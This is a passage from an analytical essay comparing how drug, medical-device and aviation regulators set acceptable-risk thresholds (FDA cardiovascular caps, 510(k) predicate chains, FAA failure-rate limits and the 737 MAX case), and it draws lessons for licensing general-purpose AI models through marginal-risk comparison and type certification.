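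These trials were large and expensive. Regier and colleagues count almost 50,000 participants in the first six, with a typical trial enrolling 5,000 to 15,000. In AJMC's *Cardiovascular Outcomes Trials Now a Mainstay of ADA Sessions*, the former FDA regulator Alexander Fleming put the delay at three to four years. That would apply to a company that had to finish the whole trial before approval, but it seems high for drugs approved on early results.

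### Why the FDA dropped the caps

In October 2018 the FDA asked its advisers whether companies should still have to rule out an unacceptable cardiovascular risk for every new diabetes drug, even without any sign of a problem. They voted 10 to 9 in favour, according to AJMC's *Narrow Vote Calls for Keeping Drug Safety Trials but Many See Changes*, and members on both sides wanted changes.

The FDA withdrew the guidance in March 2020 because no trial had found an increase in the risk the guidance targeted, and because the agency's advisers wanted safety data on more than heart attacks and strokes. The replacement, the FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), sets no general cap on risk. It recommends at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug in late-stage trials, with 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two years. The trials should include at least 500 people with moderate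 or severe kidney disease, 600 with cardiovascular disease and 600 aged over 65. If a specific concern arises before approval, the FDA may still ask for enough events to rule out a meaningful level of risk.

This gives broader safety evidence but less certainty about cardiovascular risk. Suppose a company matches the 4,000 patient-years with an equal control group, and 2% of patients a year have a cardiovascular event. That gives about 160 events, and an even split between the groups would put the upper bound at about 1.36. This evidence would have met the 1.8 cap but not the 1.3 cap, and the company no longer has a standard duty to keep collecting events after approval.

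In May 2026, the FDA website still listed the replacement as a draft and "not for implementation". The agency had withdrawn its old rule more than six years earlier and had not formally adopted a new one.

### A fair price, or the wrong target?

Nissen, whose analysis had started the scare, told Regier and colleagues that diabetes drugs lacked good trials and promised to "fight like a demon" against any rollback. Supporters of the rule can point to what it taught doctors. The American College of Cardiology's *2020 FDA Guidance for Diabetes Drug Development* (2021) stresses that several trials designed to rule out harm also found benefits to the heart and kidneys. Companies could have looked for these benefits voluntarily, but Silvio Inzucchi, who helped run the empagliflozin trial, conceded that it might never have happened without the guidance. Inzucchi, a diabetes specialist, had earlier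 called such trials an enormous waste when there was no suspicion of harm.

Robert Ratner of the American Diabetes Association thought the trials had taught researchers very little about cardiovascular disease. He and other critics would rather have spent the resources on comparing drugs or studying prevention. Several experts added that the trials were too short and that their high-risk patients didn't represent everyone who would take the drugs. Regier and colleagues concluded that the benefits might not match the costs. They worked for a firm that did business with diabetes companies, and most of the experts they interviewed, supporters and critics alike, also had ties to the industry.

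*Estimating the incremental net health benefit of requirements for cardiovascular risk evaluation* (Chawla, Mytelka and colleagues, 2014) gives the harshest estimate. It predicts a net loss of 1.8 million life-years over 35 years. Safer drugs would save 0.02 million life-years, but delays would lose 0.18 million, and another 1.64 million would be lost because companies would develop fewer drugs. About nine-tenths of the net loss therefore depends on the assumption that research budgets stay constant, so that larger trials mean fewer drugs. The breakdown also omits the benefit of discovering that a drug protects the heart, as happened with empagliflozin a year later.

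None of the drugs in the eight trials proved harmful, but that doesn't settle the matter. With only eight drugs, the exact version of the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 31% on the share of such drugs that are harmful. The bound should be higher, because the eight drugs came from only three classes and were not independent. Companies may also have abandoned riskier compounds before paying for a trial, in which case the trial requirement prevented harm that nobody recorded.

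On balance, the knowledge was probably quite valuable, although much of its value came from finding benefits that the caps were not designed to detect. The case for repeating the full exercise for every later drug is weaker. As a compromise, Sharma, Pagidipati and colleagues recommended that regulators keep only the 1.3 cap for approval and consider adding heart failure or kidney outcomes to the main measure. Adding those outcomes would have broadened what the trials were designed to find, but keeping only the 1.3 cap would have ended early approval on 122 events.

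### What a cap needs

The FDA could use a cap because it had specified which diagnoses counted as harm. It also had a comparison group of patients on placebo who could take other diabetes drugs, so the ratio measured the new drug's risk against that of ordinary care. And heart attacks and strokes were common enough among the patients studied for a company to record hundreds of them in a few years.

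A regulator could not cap biological attacks in this way, because it would not wait for 122 of them to happen. It would have to cap something that testers can count before release, such as a general-purpose AI model's harmful answers, and it would need a separate argument linking that count to the chance of an attack.

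## Judging by comparison: medical devices and marginal risk

A regulator can avoid setting an absolute cap on harm by comparing a new product with one already on sale. Most medical devices reach the US market this way, more than 3,000 a year according to RAPS (2023). The FDA asks whether the new device is as safe and effective as an older one, and usually doesn't reassess the older one's safety. AI developers make a similar comparison when they argue that a new model adds little danger beyond that of existing models.

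### Three classes of device

Since 1976, US law has sorted medical devices by the risk to patients if they fail. Class I devices, such as bandages, need only general controls, such as labelling rules, and companies can sell most of them without FDA review. Class II devices, such as most surgical meshes, also need special controls written for that type of device. Class III includes devices that keep people alive, such as pacemakers, and others whose risks the FDA can't be confident of controlling with general and special controls.

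The amount of evidence depends on the class and on whether a similar device already exists.

| Route | What the FDA compares | Usual clinical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval, for Class III | The device's probable benefits with its probable risks | Clinical studies |
| De Novo classification, for new types of low- or moderate-risk device | The same | Typically a clinical study if the risk is moderate |
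| 510(k) clearance, mostly for Class II | The new device with one already on sale | Often none, with laboratory tests instead |
| Humanitarian exemption, for conditions affecting at most 8,000 people a year | Benefits with risks, taking other treatments into account | Limited, with no need to prove effectiveness |

To get premarket approval, a company has to give the FDA "reasonable assurance" that its device is safe and effective. The device counts as safe if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate instructions and warnings. It counts as effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for. Under *21 CFR § 860.7* (2012), companies may submit any form of evidence, but the FDA relies only on "valid scientific evidence", which can include well-documented case histories as well as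 controlled trials, but not isolated case reports or unsupported opinions. The rule gives no figure for acceptable risk or the confidence level.

To get 510(k) clearance, a company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. According to the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), an equivalent device goes into the same class as its predicate, while one that isn't equivalent goes into Class III. The De Novo route exists so that a fairly harmless device doesn't need premarket approval merely because nobody has made one like it before.

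### How much doubt the FDA will accept

Under the FDA's *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019), the agency may accept more doubt about a device when the illness is serious, the alternatives are poor, or patients say they would take the chance. The agency also considers how hard a large study would be to run, whether warnings would reduce the risk, and whether the company could realistically settle the remaining questions after approval.

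One example in the guidance is a device for a condition that resists current treatments. The FDA wants it to work in more than 70% of patients. The company treats everyone in its study with the device, and it works in 74% of them. The device passes if the lower end of the confidence interval for that rate is above 70%. The FDA then varies the one-sided significance level.

| Significance level | Patients in the FDA's example | Patients needed for 90% power | Study after approval |
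|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 535 | About 1,330 | None |
| 5% | 385 | About 1,080 | Modest |
| 20% | 125 | About 560 | Substantial |

The FDA calculated its patient numbers without accounting for statistical power. If the device really works in 74% of patients, about half of these studies will find a lower rate and fail. The third column corrects for this with a standard approximation. With the correction, relaxing the significance level from 2.5% to 20% reduces the number of patients needed by 58%, compared with 77% in the FDA's version.

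The guidance describes the 125-patient study as making the company "80% confident" that the device beats 70%. The 80% is a coverage rate, and the probability that the claim is true again depends on the prior. If the odds start even and the study has 90% power, a pass at the 2.5% significance level gives a 97% probability that the device is good enough, and a pass at the 20% level gives 82%. For a pass at the 20% level to give 97%, laboratory tests and other evidence would have to raise the prior from 50% to 89%.

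That is more plausible for a device than for a drug. The FDA argues that engineers generally have a better understanding of how devices work and fail, and that they improve devices largely through design and laboratory testing. It also stresses that the examples are not policy and that the greatest uncertainty in them would rarely be appropriate. Recruiting patients for studies after approval is difficult, because those who can already get the device have little reason to join.

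### Small differences along a chain

The 2019 guidance doesn't cover 510(k) clearance, where doubt can build up in another way. Each newly cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next, so a device may be quite similar to its predicate but very different from the first device in the chain.

*Left to Their Own Devices* gives an example of this "predicate creep". In 1995 the FDA cleared a system that tested for illicit drugs. It became the predicate for software that helped diagnose autoimmune disorders, and that software became the predicate for a 2008 test to find where a tumour had started. All three used a computer to compare a sample with a database.

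Surgical meshes have some of the longest documented chains. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the ancestry of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. Zargar and Carr found 400 earlier devices, 97% of them descended from six meshes that were on sale before the 1976 law, when companies didn't have to prove safety or effectiveness. The recent meshes had an average of seven generations behind them. Eleven meshes had more than 100 descendants each, and they found no clinical data in the public FDA files for any of these 11, although many of the files were incomplete.

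Suppose each new mesh could cause up to 10% more complications than its predicate, a difference that a small study would easily miss. After seven generations, the complication rate could be about 95% higher than the original (1.1^7 ≈ 1.95), even though each mesh had appeared similar to its predicate.

Flaws can also pass down a chain before anyone notices them. Of the 74 recent meshes with traceable predicates, 12 descended from three meshes that companies had since recalled for design or material flaws. This doesn't prove that the 12 have the same flaws, since they might resemble the recalled meshes in other respects. But the FDA lists only a device's immediate predicates, so a surgeon would have to trace the chain to learn whether a mesh descended from a recalled one.

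Larger studies have looked at whether devices are more likely to be recalled if their predicates were. A Class I recall is the most serious kind, with a high probability of serious harm or death (Class I devices, by contrast, are the least risky kind). *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) identified the predicates of 127 cleared devices that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Of these devices, 56 (44%) had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall. Devices cleared using a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later as devices in a matched comparison group (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

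That is a strong association, but copying a bad design is only one possible explanation. Some types of device are hard to make safely, and a company with poor quality control could have two recalls for unrelated reasons. A second study, which RAPS describes, covered 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. About 11% had a Class I or Class II recall, and only 6.1% of those recalled devices had cited a predicate with a recall of its own. MedTech Dive adds that devices citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled. Devices citing older predicates had fewer recalls, which suggests that long use is some evidence of safety.

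### The case for 510(k)

Defenders of the route can cite the same figures, because about 89% of the cleared devices had no recall of either kind. The FDA could hardly require a clinical trial for each of 3,000 devices a year, many of which are minor improvements on something doctors already use. Clearance is also faster. For AI-enabled devices in 2024, the median review took 151 days under 510(k) and 372 days under De Novo, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025).

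The strictest route also misses some problems. Craven (2026) reports in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* that 35% of 193 high-risk devices given premarket approval between 2014 and 2023 later had serious recalls. The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, whereas the main studies had typically followed patients for six to nine months. About 72% of the recalls had causes that were present before the device went on sale, most often in its design.

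The lower recall rate for 510(k) devices, 11% against 35% for premarket approval, doesn't show that 510(k) is safer, because premarket approval is for more dangerous devices and the two studies covered different recalls and periods. Within the premarket approval group, Class I recalls affected 33% of devices whose main study had no comparison group, but 6% of those tested against a comparison group treated at the same time. That suggests better clinical evidence may prevent some of the worst failures, although recalls in that study had no consistent link to most other features of the devices or their trials.

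The 510(k) process seems a sensible way to check a small change to a device with a good record. It is much weaker when the chain of comparisons is long and nobody properly tested the first device.

### Updating a device within limits

Software makes chains grow faster, because a company may want to retrain an AI-enabled device several times a year. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve a set of changes in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA's current guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), also explains which changes still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

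For example, a company that sells software for spotting strokes on brain scans might get permission to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The plan could require each version to find at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If the company compared each version only with the last one, the software could get slightly worse every time. A fixed test with a fixed pass mark limits that decline, at least in whatever the test measures. The company would still need a new application before its software could diagnose tumours.

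Congress seems to have seen the danger of drift. The law it passed in December 2022 to authorise these plans bars companies from using an updated version as a predicate, so they have to compare a new device with the version the FDA originally cleared or approved.

Few companies used the plans at first. Almarie and colleagues found them in 28 of the 168 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. They also found that 95% of the 168 went through 510(k), and that more than a third of the predicates were not AI-enabled devices.

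### Devices built on generative AI

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. In August the agency published a discussion paper on how it might evaluate such devices. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not guidance and sets no expectations about evidence. Companies and others had sent more than 500 comments by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

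The paper acknowledges that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test. It suggests assessing competence instead, roughly as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. Lenz (2026) describes two stages in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The company would first run the device on standard tests of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour. It would then check the device in more realistic conditions, for example by running it alongside doctors or having actors play patients.

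How much evidence a device needs would depend on what it does, from providing information to acting on its own, and on the consequences of a wrong output. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't specify how much testing each level of risk would require, or how the levels correspond to the three device classes.

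The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for close monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device companies, says the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

Many of these devices will run on another company's general-purpose model, and the FDA would evaluate the finished device rather than the model. The agency could then test the device against its intended use, but an update to the underlying model could change the device even if its manufacturer does nothing. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency wants advice on how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes. Model developers might also voluntarily give the FDA confidential information that device makers could refer to in their applications.

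### Marginal risk

A regulator of general-purpose models would have to judge the underlying model itself. It could still use a comparison, by looking at marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what existing models and tools already allow:

> marginal risk = risk with the new model available − risk without it

Both terms include everything else that people can use. If anyone can already download a model that helps equally well with a cyberattack, refusing the new one prevents very little harm and may be a false rejection.

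Some developers build this comparison into their thresholds. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, described earlier, concerns additional expected harm. Another framework's test, whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, also depends on what other tools can do.

A developer can also use marginal risk to justify weaker safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had to confirm that this had happened, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025, on the grounds that Anthropic itself would add little to the risk. Anthropic promised that if it used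 the clause, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI's last condition stops it from lowering its safeguards to its rival's level. But the least careful developer still determines how far those safeguards can fall, and OpenAI would assess any increase in risk against a baseline that the rival's release had already raised.

As with the meshes, the baseline can rise a long way even if each release adds only a little risk. Suppose the chance of some serious attack is 1% a year, and a regulator lets each new model raise it by up to a tenth of its current level. After 24 releases that each add the full tenth, the chance is nearly 10% a year. With many companies releasing models, 24 releases might take only a few years.

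Poor measurement can have the same effect even under a rule that allows no increase. If the old model completes 20 of 100 dangerous tasks and the new one completes 25, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 percentage points lower to 17 higher. A developer could report no significant difference and release a model that is considerably more dangerous. As with the cap on heart attacks, a regulator would need to require an upper bound on the difference.

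Developers can also use each other's releases to justify their own. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1% a year with no capable model available and 5% with one or more. Companies A and B each plan to release one. A can argue that its model adds no risk because B's will be available anyway, and B can argue the same about A's. A regulator that accepts both arguments will approve both models, which together raise the chance from 1% to 5%.

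A regulator with authority over both companies doesn't have to accept either excuse, because it can refuse both models. Its baseline should include only models it can't remove, such as those that people have already downloaded or that foreign companies offer beyond its reach. The baseline should exclude a model that runs only on a domestic company's servers, since the regulator could order the company to withdraw it. A company deciding alone has a better case for including its rivals' models in the baseline, so the same marginal-risk argument may be reasonable for a developer but wrong for a regulator.

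The regulator could also limit the total increase in risk since a fixed date. In the earlier example, it might let each model raise the chance of an attack by 10% but allow a total rise of no more than 50%. Four releases that each raised the chance by 10% would raise it by 46% in total, and a fifth would exceed the total limit. This seems unfair to the fifth developer, whose model may be barely more dangerous than the fourth, but the alternative is no limit on the total.

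Even a fixed date doesn't make the starting point safe. Today's models, like the pre-1976 meshes, went on sale before they had to meet an approval threshold. A new model may also have abilities that no earlier model had. It would then have no predicate for those abilities, and the regulator would need something closer to De Novo review.

A regulator can also reassess the baseline. After reports of serious complications, the FDA issued orders in 2014 to move meshes for pelvic organ prolapse from Class II to Class III. As Zargar and Carr explain, manufacturers then had to seek premarket approval for meshes already on sale as well as new ones. A regulator could do the same with a model on a company's servers, but it could not recall one that people had already downloaded.

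## Acceptable failure rates: aircraft and one in a billion per flight hour

The FAA states how much risk is acceptable in aircraft systems, which a regulator can avoid doing when it compares a product with its predecessor. The FAA's rule for the systems of large airliners, 14 CFR 25.1309, limits how often each kind of failure may happen, with stricter limits for worse consequences. The limit for a failure that would bring down an aircraft is about one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can measure a rate that low before an aircraft enters service, so manufacturers have to show in other ways that their systems meet the limit.

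### Severity and permitted probability

The manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail, which the FAA calls failure conditions, and puts each into one of five classes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current advisory circular on the rule, gives a permitted probability for each class.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
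| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion |

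The figures are guidelines for interpreting the words in the rule. The FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit for the two most severe classes, because data on component failures are imprecise.

"Extremely improbable" is defined verbally as a failure that nobody expects to happen during the operational life of all aircraft of that type. If a manufacturer sells 5,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 300 million hours in total. A failure condition with a probability of exactly one in a billion per flight hour would have a 26% chance of happening at least once in that time. The numerical limit roughly matches the verbal definition, but it is less strict for a large fleet.

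A calculated failure rate below one in a billion per flight hour isn't enough for approval. No single failure may cause a catastrophe unless it is so implausible that any experienced engineer would rule it out, and the manufacturer can't use a probability to justify that exception. If experience shows that a supposedly extremely improbable failure can happen, the manufacturer can't use the calculation to justify the design.

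British nuclear regulation has two risk thresholds instead of the FAA's one. Between the unacceptable level of 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and the broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". This means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An aircraft manufacturer that has reached one in a billion has no general duty under 25.1309 to reduce the risk further. Another difference is that the nuclear thresholds limit the risk of death, whereas the FAA's applies to each failure condition separately.

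### Where the figure came from

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. They decided that Concorde's systems should together cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

Checking that total meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft and adding up the results, which proved impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the allowance:

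> (1 per million hours × 10%) / 100 = 1 per billion hours

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the figure since. The figure was based on the safety record at the time, a rough estimate and an assumption made for convenience. If a modern aircraft had 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems would cause one severe accident per million flight hours, which was the old rate for accidents from all causes. Regulators can't tell much about total risk from a limit on each failure condition unless they also know how many conditions there are.

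Most failure conditions on a real aircraft are probably much rarer than the limit allows. The FAA stresses that the figures are not targets for the accident rate. It has left them unchanged because aircraft designed under the whole method, including the ban on single failures, have been acceptably safe in service. *Certified Safe* counts two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and its publication in 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. A mid-air collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, but it was not the kind of system failure that 25.1309 covers. The record is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't show whether one in a billion was the right number.

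### A small fault tree

A manufacturer can't estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure by waiting for one to happen, so it calculates the probability from the failure rates of parts, which fail more often. One tool is a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the catastrophe and traces back through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Suppose an aircraft becomes uncontrollable if both of its flight computers stop during the same one-hour flight. A computer stops if its processor fails, which happens 6 times per million hours, or if its power supply fails, which happens 4 times per million hours. Where either failure is enough, the probabilities add (very nearly, when they are small). Where both have to happen, they multiply:

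> one computer stops: 0.000006 + 0.000004 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000
>
> both computers stop: 0.00001 × 0.00001 = 1 in 10 billion

The design's failure rate is one tenth of the limit, though neither of its parts is extraordinarily reliable. A laboratory could check the failure rate of either part in a reasonable time.

Multiplying is valid only if the failures are independent. If both computers run on the same power supply, they stop together 4 times per million hours, which is 4,000 times the limit. An engineer would notice a shared power supply on the wiring diagram, but other shared causes are harder to see. The computers might sit under the same leaking pipe, or a mechanic might make the same mistake on both. If only one computer failure in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other computer, both stop about once per 100 million hours, ten times the limit.

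To support a rate of one in a billion per flight hour, the manufacturer would have to know that fewer than about one failure in 10,000 is shared. It won't have seen 10,000 failures before approval, so it has to argue from the design that failures are independent. The FAA expects it to consider equipment installed close together, outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and errors in design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect several parts. If the manufacturer can't show that two failures are independent, the FAA counts them as a single failure, and it doesn't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely.

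Backups can also fail without anyone noticing. If a backup fails once per million hours and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it is already broken can reach 1 in 1,000. For the pair to meet the limit, the main component must then fail no more than once per million hours. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the previous regulations did not prevent the agency from certifying an aircraft on which a hidden failure combined with one other failure could cause a catastrophe. The new rule requires manufacturers to eliminate such hidden failures where practical and limit the rest.

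### Three billion hours

Testing the whole system would take too long. By the rule of three, an upper bound of one in a billion per hour with 95% coverage requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need about 340 years. Even after 300 million flight hours without the failure, the upper bound for the imaginary fleet above would be one in 100 million, which is ten times too high.

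Testing is more practical for less severe failures. A limit of one failure per 100,000 hours requires 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which a hundred copies could complete in about four months.

For hardware, engineers can avoid this problem by using a fault tree to combine failure rates that they can measure. This doesn't work well for software. A processor may wear out at a random moment, but a program fails when it receives an input that it handles wrongly. An identical copy fails on the same input, so running two copies gives no protection against a programming error.

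*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once, one of several workarounds the paper considers, would still take an average of 114 years to produce a failure.

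Extrapolating from a program's improvement during testing would also take too long. As programmers find and fix bugs, a program fails less often, and statisticians can fit a curve to the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this with data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to fix 23 bugs before the curve reached the required level, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to show up. Across the six programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

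Faster testing helps only when a system receives inputs slowly in normal use. A program that handled one input a month, and could be tested at ten inputs a second, would need 16 days of testing. But flight controls already handle at least ten inputs a second in normal use, so faster testing would save little time.

Another idea is to have separate teams write different versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version failed once per 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. In a 1980s experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave 27 independently written versions of a program a million test inputs, and found that versions failed together more often than they would have if the failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that no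 experiment could establish independence at the level required, because the experimenters would have to wait for joint failures that occur about once in a billion hours.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose a system has run for T hours without failing and the assessor had almost no prior information about its failure rate. The probability that it survives another t hours is then

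> T / (T + t)

After 10,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of surviving the next 10,000 but only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving the next billion. An assessor who still believes the failure rate is one in a billion per hour must have believed it before the test, because the test added almost no support for it. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as a careful development process, the record of earlier products and mathematical proof, but didn't think it could justify such a claim. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

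### Grading the work instead of the software

Aviation regulators responded by grading how carefully the manufacturer develops the software. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible and lets manufacturers use development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors. For software, it recognises the industry standard DO-178, whose current version is DO-178C.

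DO-178C assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst failure condition it could contribute to. Level A is for catastrophic failures and has 71 objectives, such as checking that every requirement is implemented in the code and that every piece of code serves a requirement. Level B has 69 objectives, Level C has 62 and Level D has 26. Software whose failure would not affect safety has none. At the higher levels, people who did not write the software must do more of the checks.

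Testing also gets stricter. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a warning that sounds when the aircraft is low, descending and has its wheels up, the tests must show that changing any one of these conditions switches the warning off.

DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate. A fault tree can therefore include failure rates for processors and power supplies, but no measured rate for programming errors. When a manufacturer reports that a computer system meets the one-in-a-billion target, it is assuming that the development process removed nearly all the dangerous mistakes from the software.

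That assumption is reasonable but hard to check. Careful reviews and demanding tests do find errors, and few airliner accidents have involved software that departed from its requirements. However, nobody has shown that Level A software fails only once in a billion hours, or that it fails a hundred times less often than Level B software, as the permitted probabilities suggest. Rigour is evidence of how carefully a team worked, but two equally careful teams can produce programs with very different faults.

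In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, raises a more practical objection. Ashmore argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a company that only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk. A regulator could grade the process and still ask for a measured failure rate where feasible.

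### The Boeing 737 MAX

A rigorous process can also produce software that correctly carries out a bad requirement. The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. False sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

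The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". FAA rules allow a major failure a probability of about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour and let it result from a single fault. Had Boeing classed it as catastrophic, the limit would have been 10,000 times stricter, and the FAA's ban on single faults that cause catastrophic failures would have ruled out a design that depended on one sensor.

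Boeing chose the lower class because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise the problem and stop it with an existing emergency procedure. It tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would. But according to the safety board, the tests did not reproduce the false sensor reading, which on the real flights also set off a vibrating control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. Congressional investigators later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic.

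The method generally handles pilot error poorly. The FAA considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew errors. If a warning is recognisable and the response doesn't overload the crew, the manufacturer may assume the crew will respond successfully, which in effect sets the pilots' failure rate to zero. But if a sensor fault occurs once per 100,000 hours and pilots mishandle one fault in 100, the result is a crash every 10 million hours, a hundred times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures.

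The FAA might have caught the mistake, but it delegates much of its review to the manufacturer's own employees. During development, Boeing gave MCAS much more power to move the tail at low speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing did not submit certification documents describing the change, and that key FAA certification engineers did not know about it, although the agency's flight-test staff did. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a charge of conspiring to defraud the government over the aircraft. *Certified Safe* suggests that an AI developer would have more to lose from deceiving a regulator, because it needs approval for new models far more often than Boeing does for new aircraft.

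After the first crash, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. It told airlines to remind pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after the analysis. The FAA had accepted some risk for a limited time, again relying on pilots to respond as expected.

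The main problem was the severity judgment, not the arithmetic. A fault tree gives the probability of a failure condition, but people have to decide how severe that condition is. If they get the severity wrong, the design has to meet the wrong probability limit, and the software may also get less scrutiny, because its DO-178C level depends on the same classification.

### Machine learning in aircraft

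Machine learning undermines parts of DO-178C even when a system has one narrow job, such as a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image. A single image may execute every line of the code, so a code coverage test reveals very little. The network's behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers, and an engineer can't trace each of them back to a requirement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to supplement the usual process with "learning assurance". Its 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Under learning assurance, the developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training data represent those conditions, and tests the trained model on separate data. In November 2025, EASA proposed a first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, initially for systems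 based on supervised and unsupervised learning.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is less detailed. It separates "learned" AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. The FAA wants to start with lower-risk uses, proceed in small steps, and work within the existing safety rules where possible.

Both agencies therefore depend on knowing what a system will do and the conditions it will operate in. A company could freeze a general-purpose model before release, as a manufacturer can freeze a runway detector, but it would find it much harder to show that its test data represent every condition in which people will use the model.

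### Type certification for AI models

*Certified Safe*, Salvador's 2024 proposal, adapts the FAA's procedure for certifying aircraft to general-purpose models. Before an aircraft type enters service, the FAA and the manufacturer agree on a certification basis, a list of requirements that the design must meet. Some are specific, such as ten minutes of emergency lighting after a landing. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual features, and set 32 for the Airbus A380.

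Salvador's hypothetical Federal AI Administration would cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a level that no existing model had reached, according to the proposal. The agency would intervene before training as well as before release, partly because someone could steal a dangerous model as soon as it existed.

To get permission to train, a developer would describe the model, its training data and its security. It would also predict the model's performance at several points during training, with an error range for each prediction. If the model turned out to be much more capable than predicted, the agency could demand stronger safeguards or stop the training. This is one of the more promising parts of the proposal, because anyone can check whether the predictions were right. However, it would reveal unexpected progress only on the abilities the developer had thought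 to measure.

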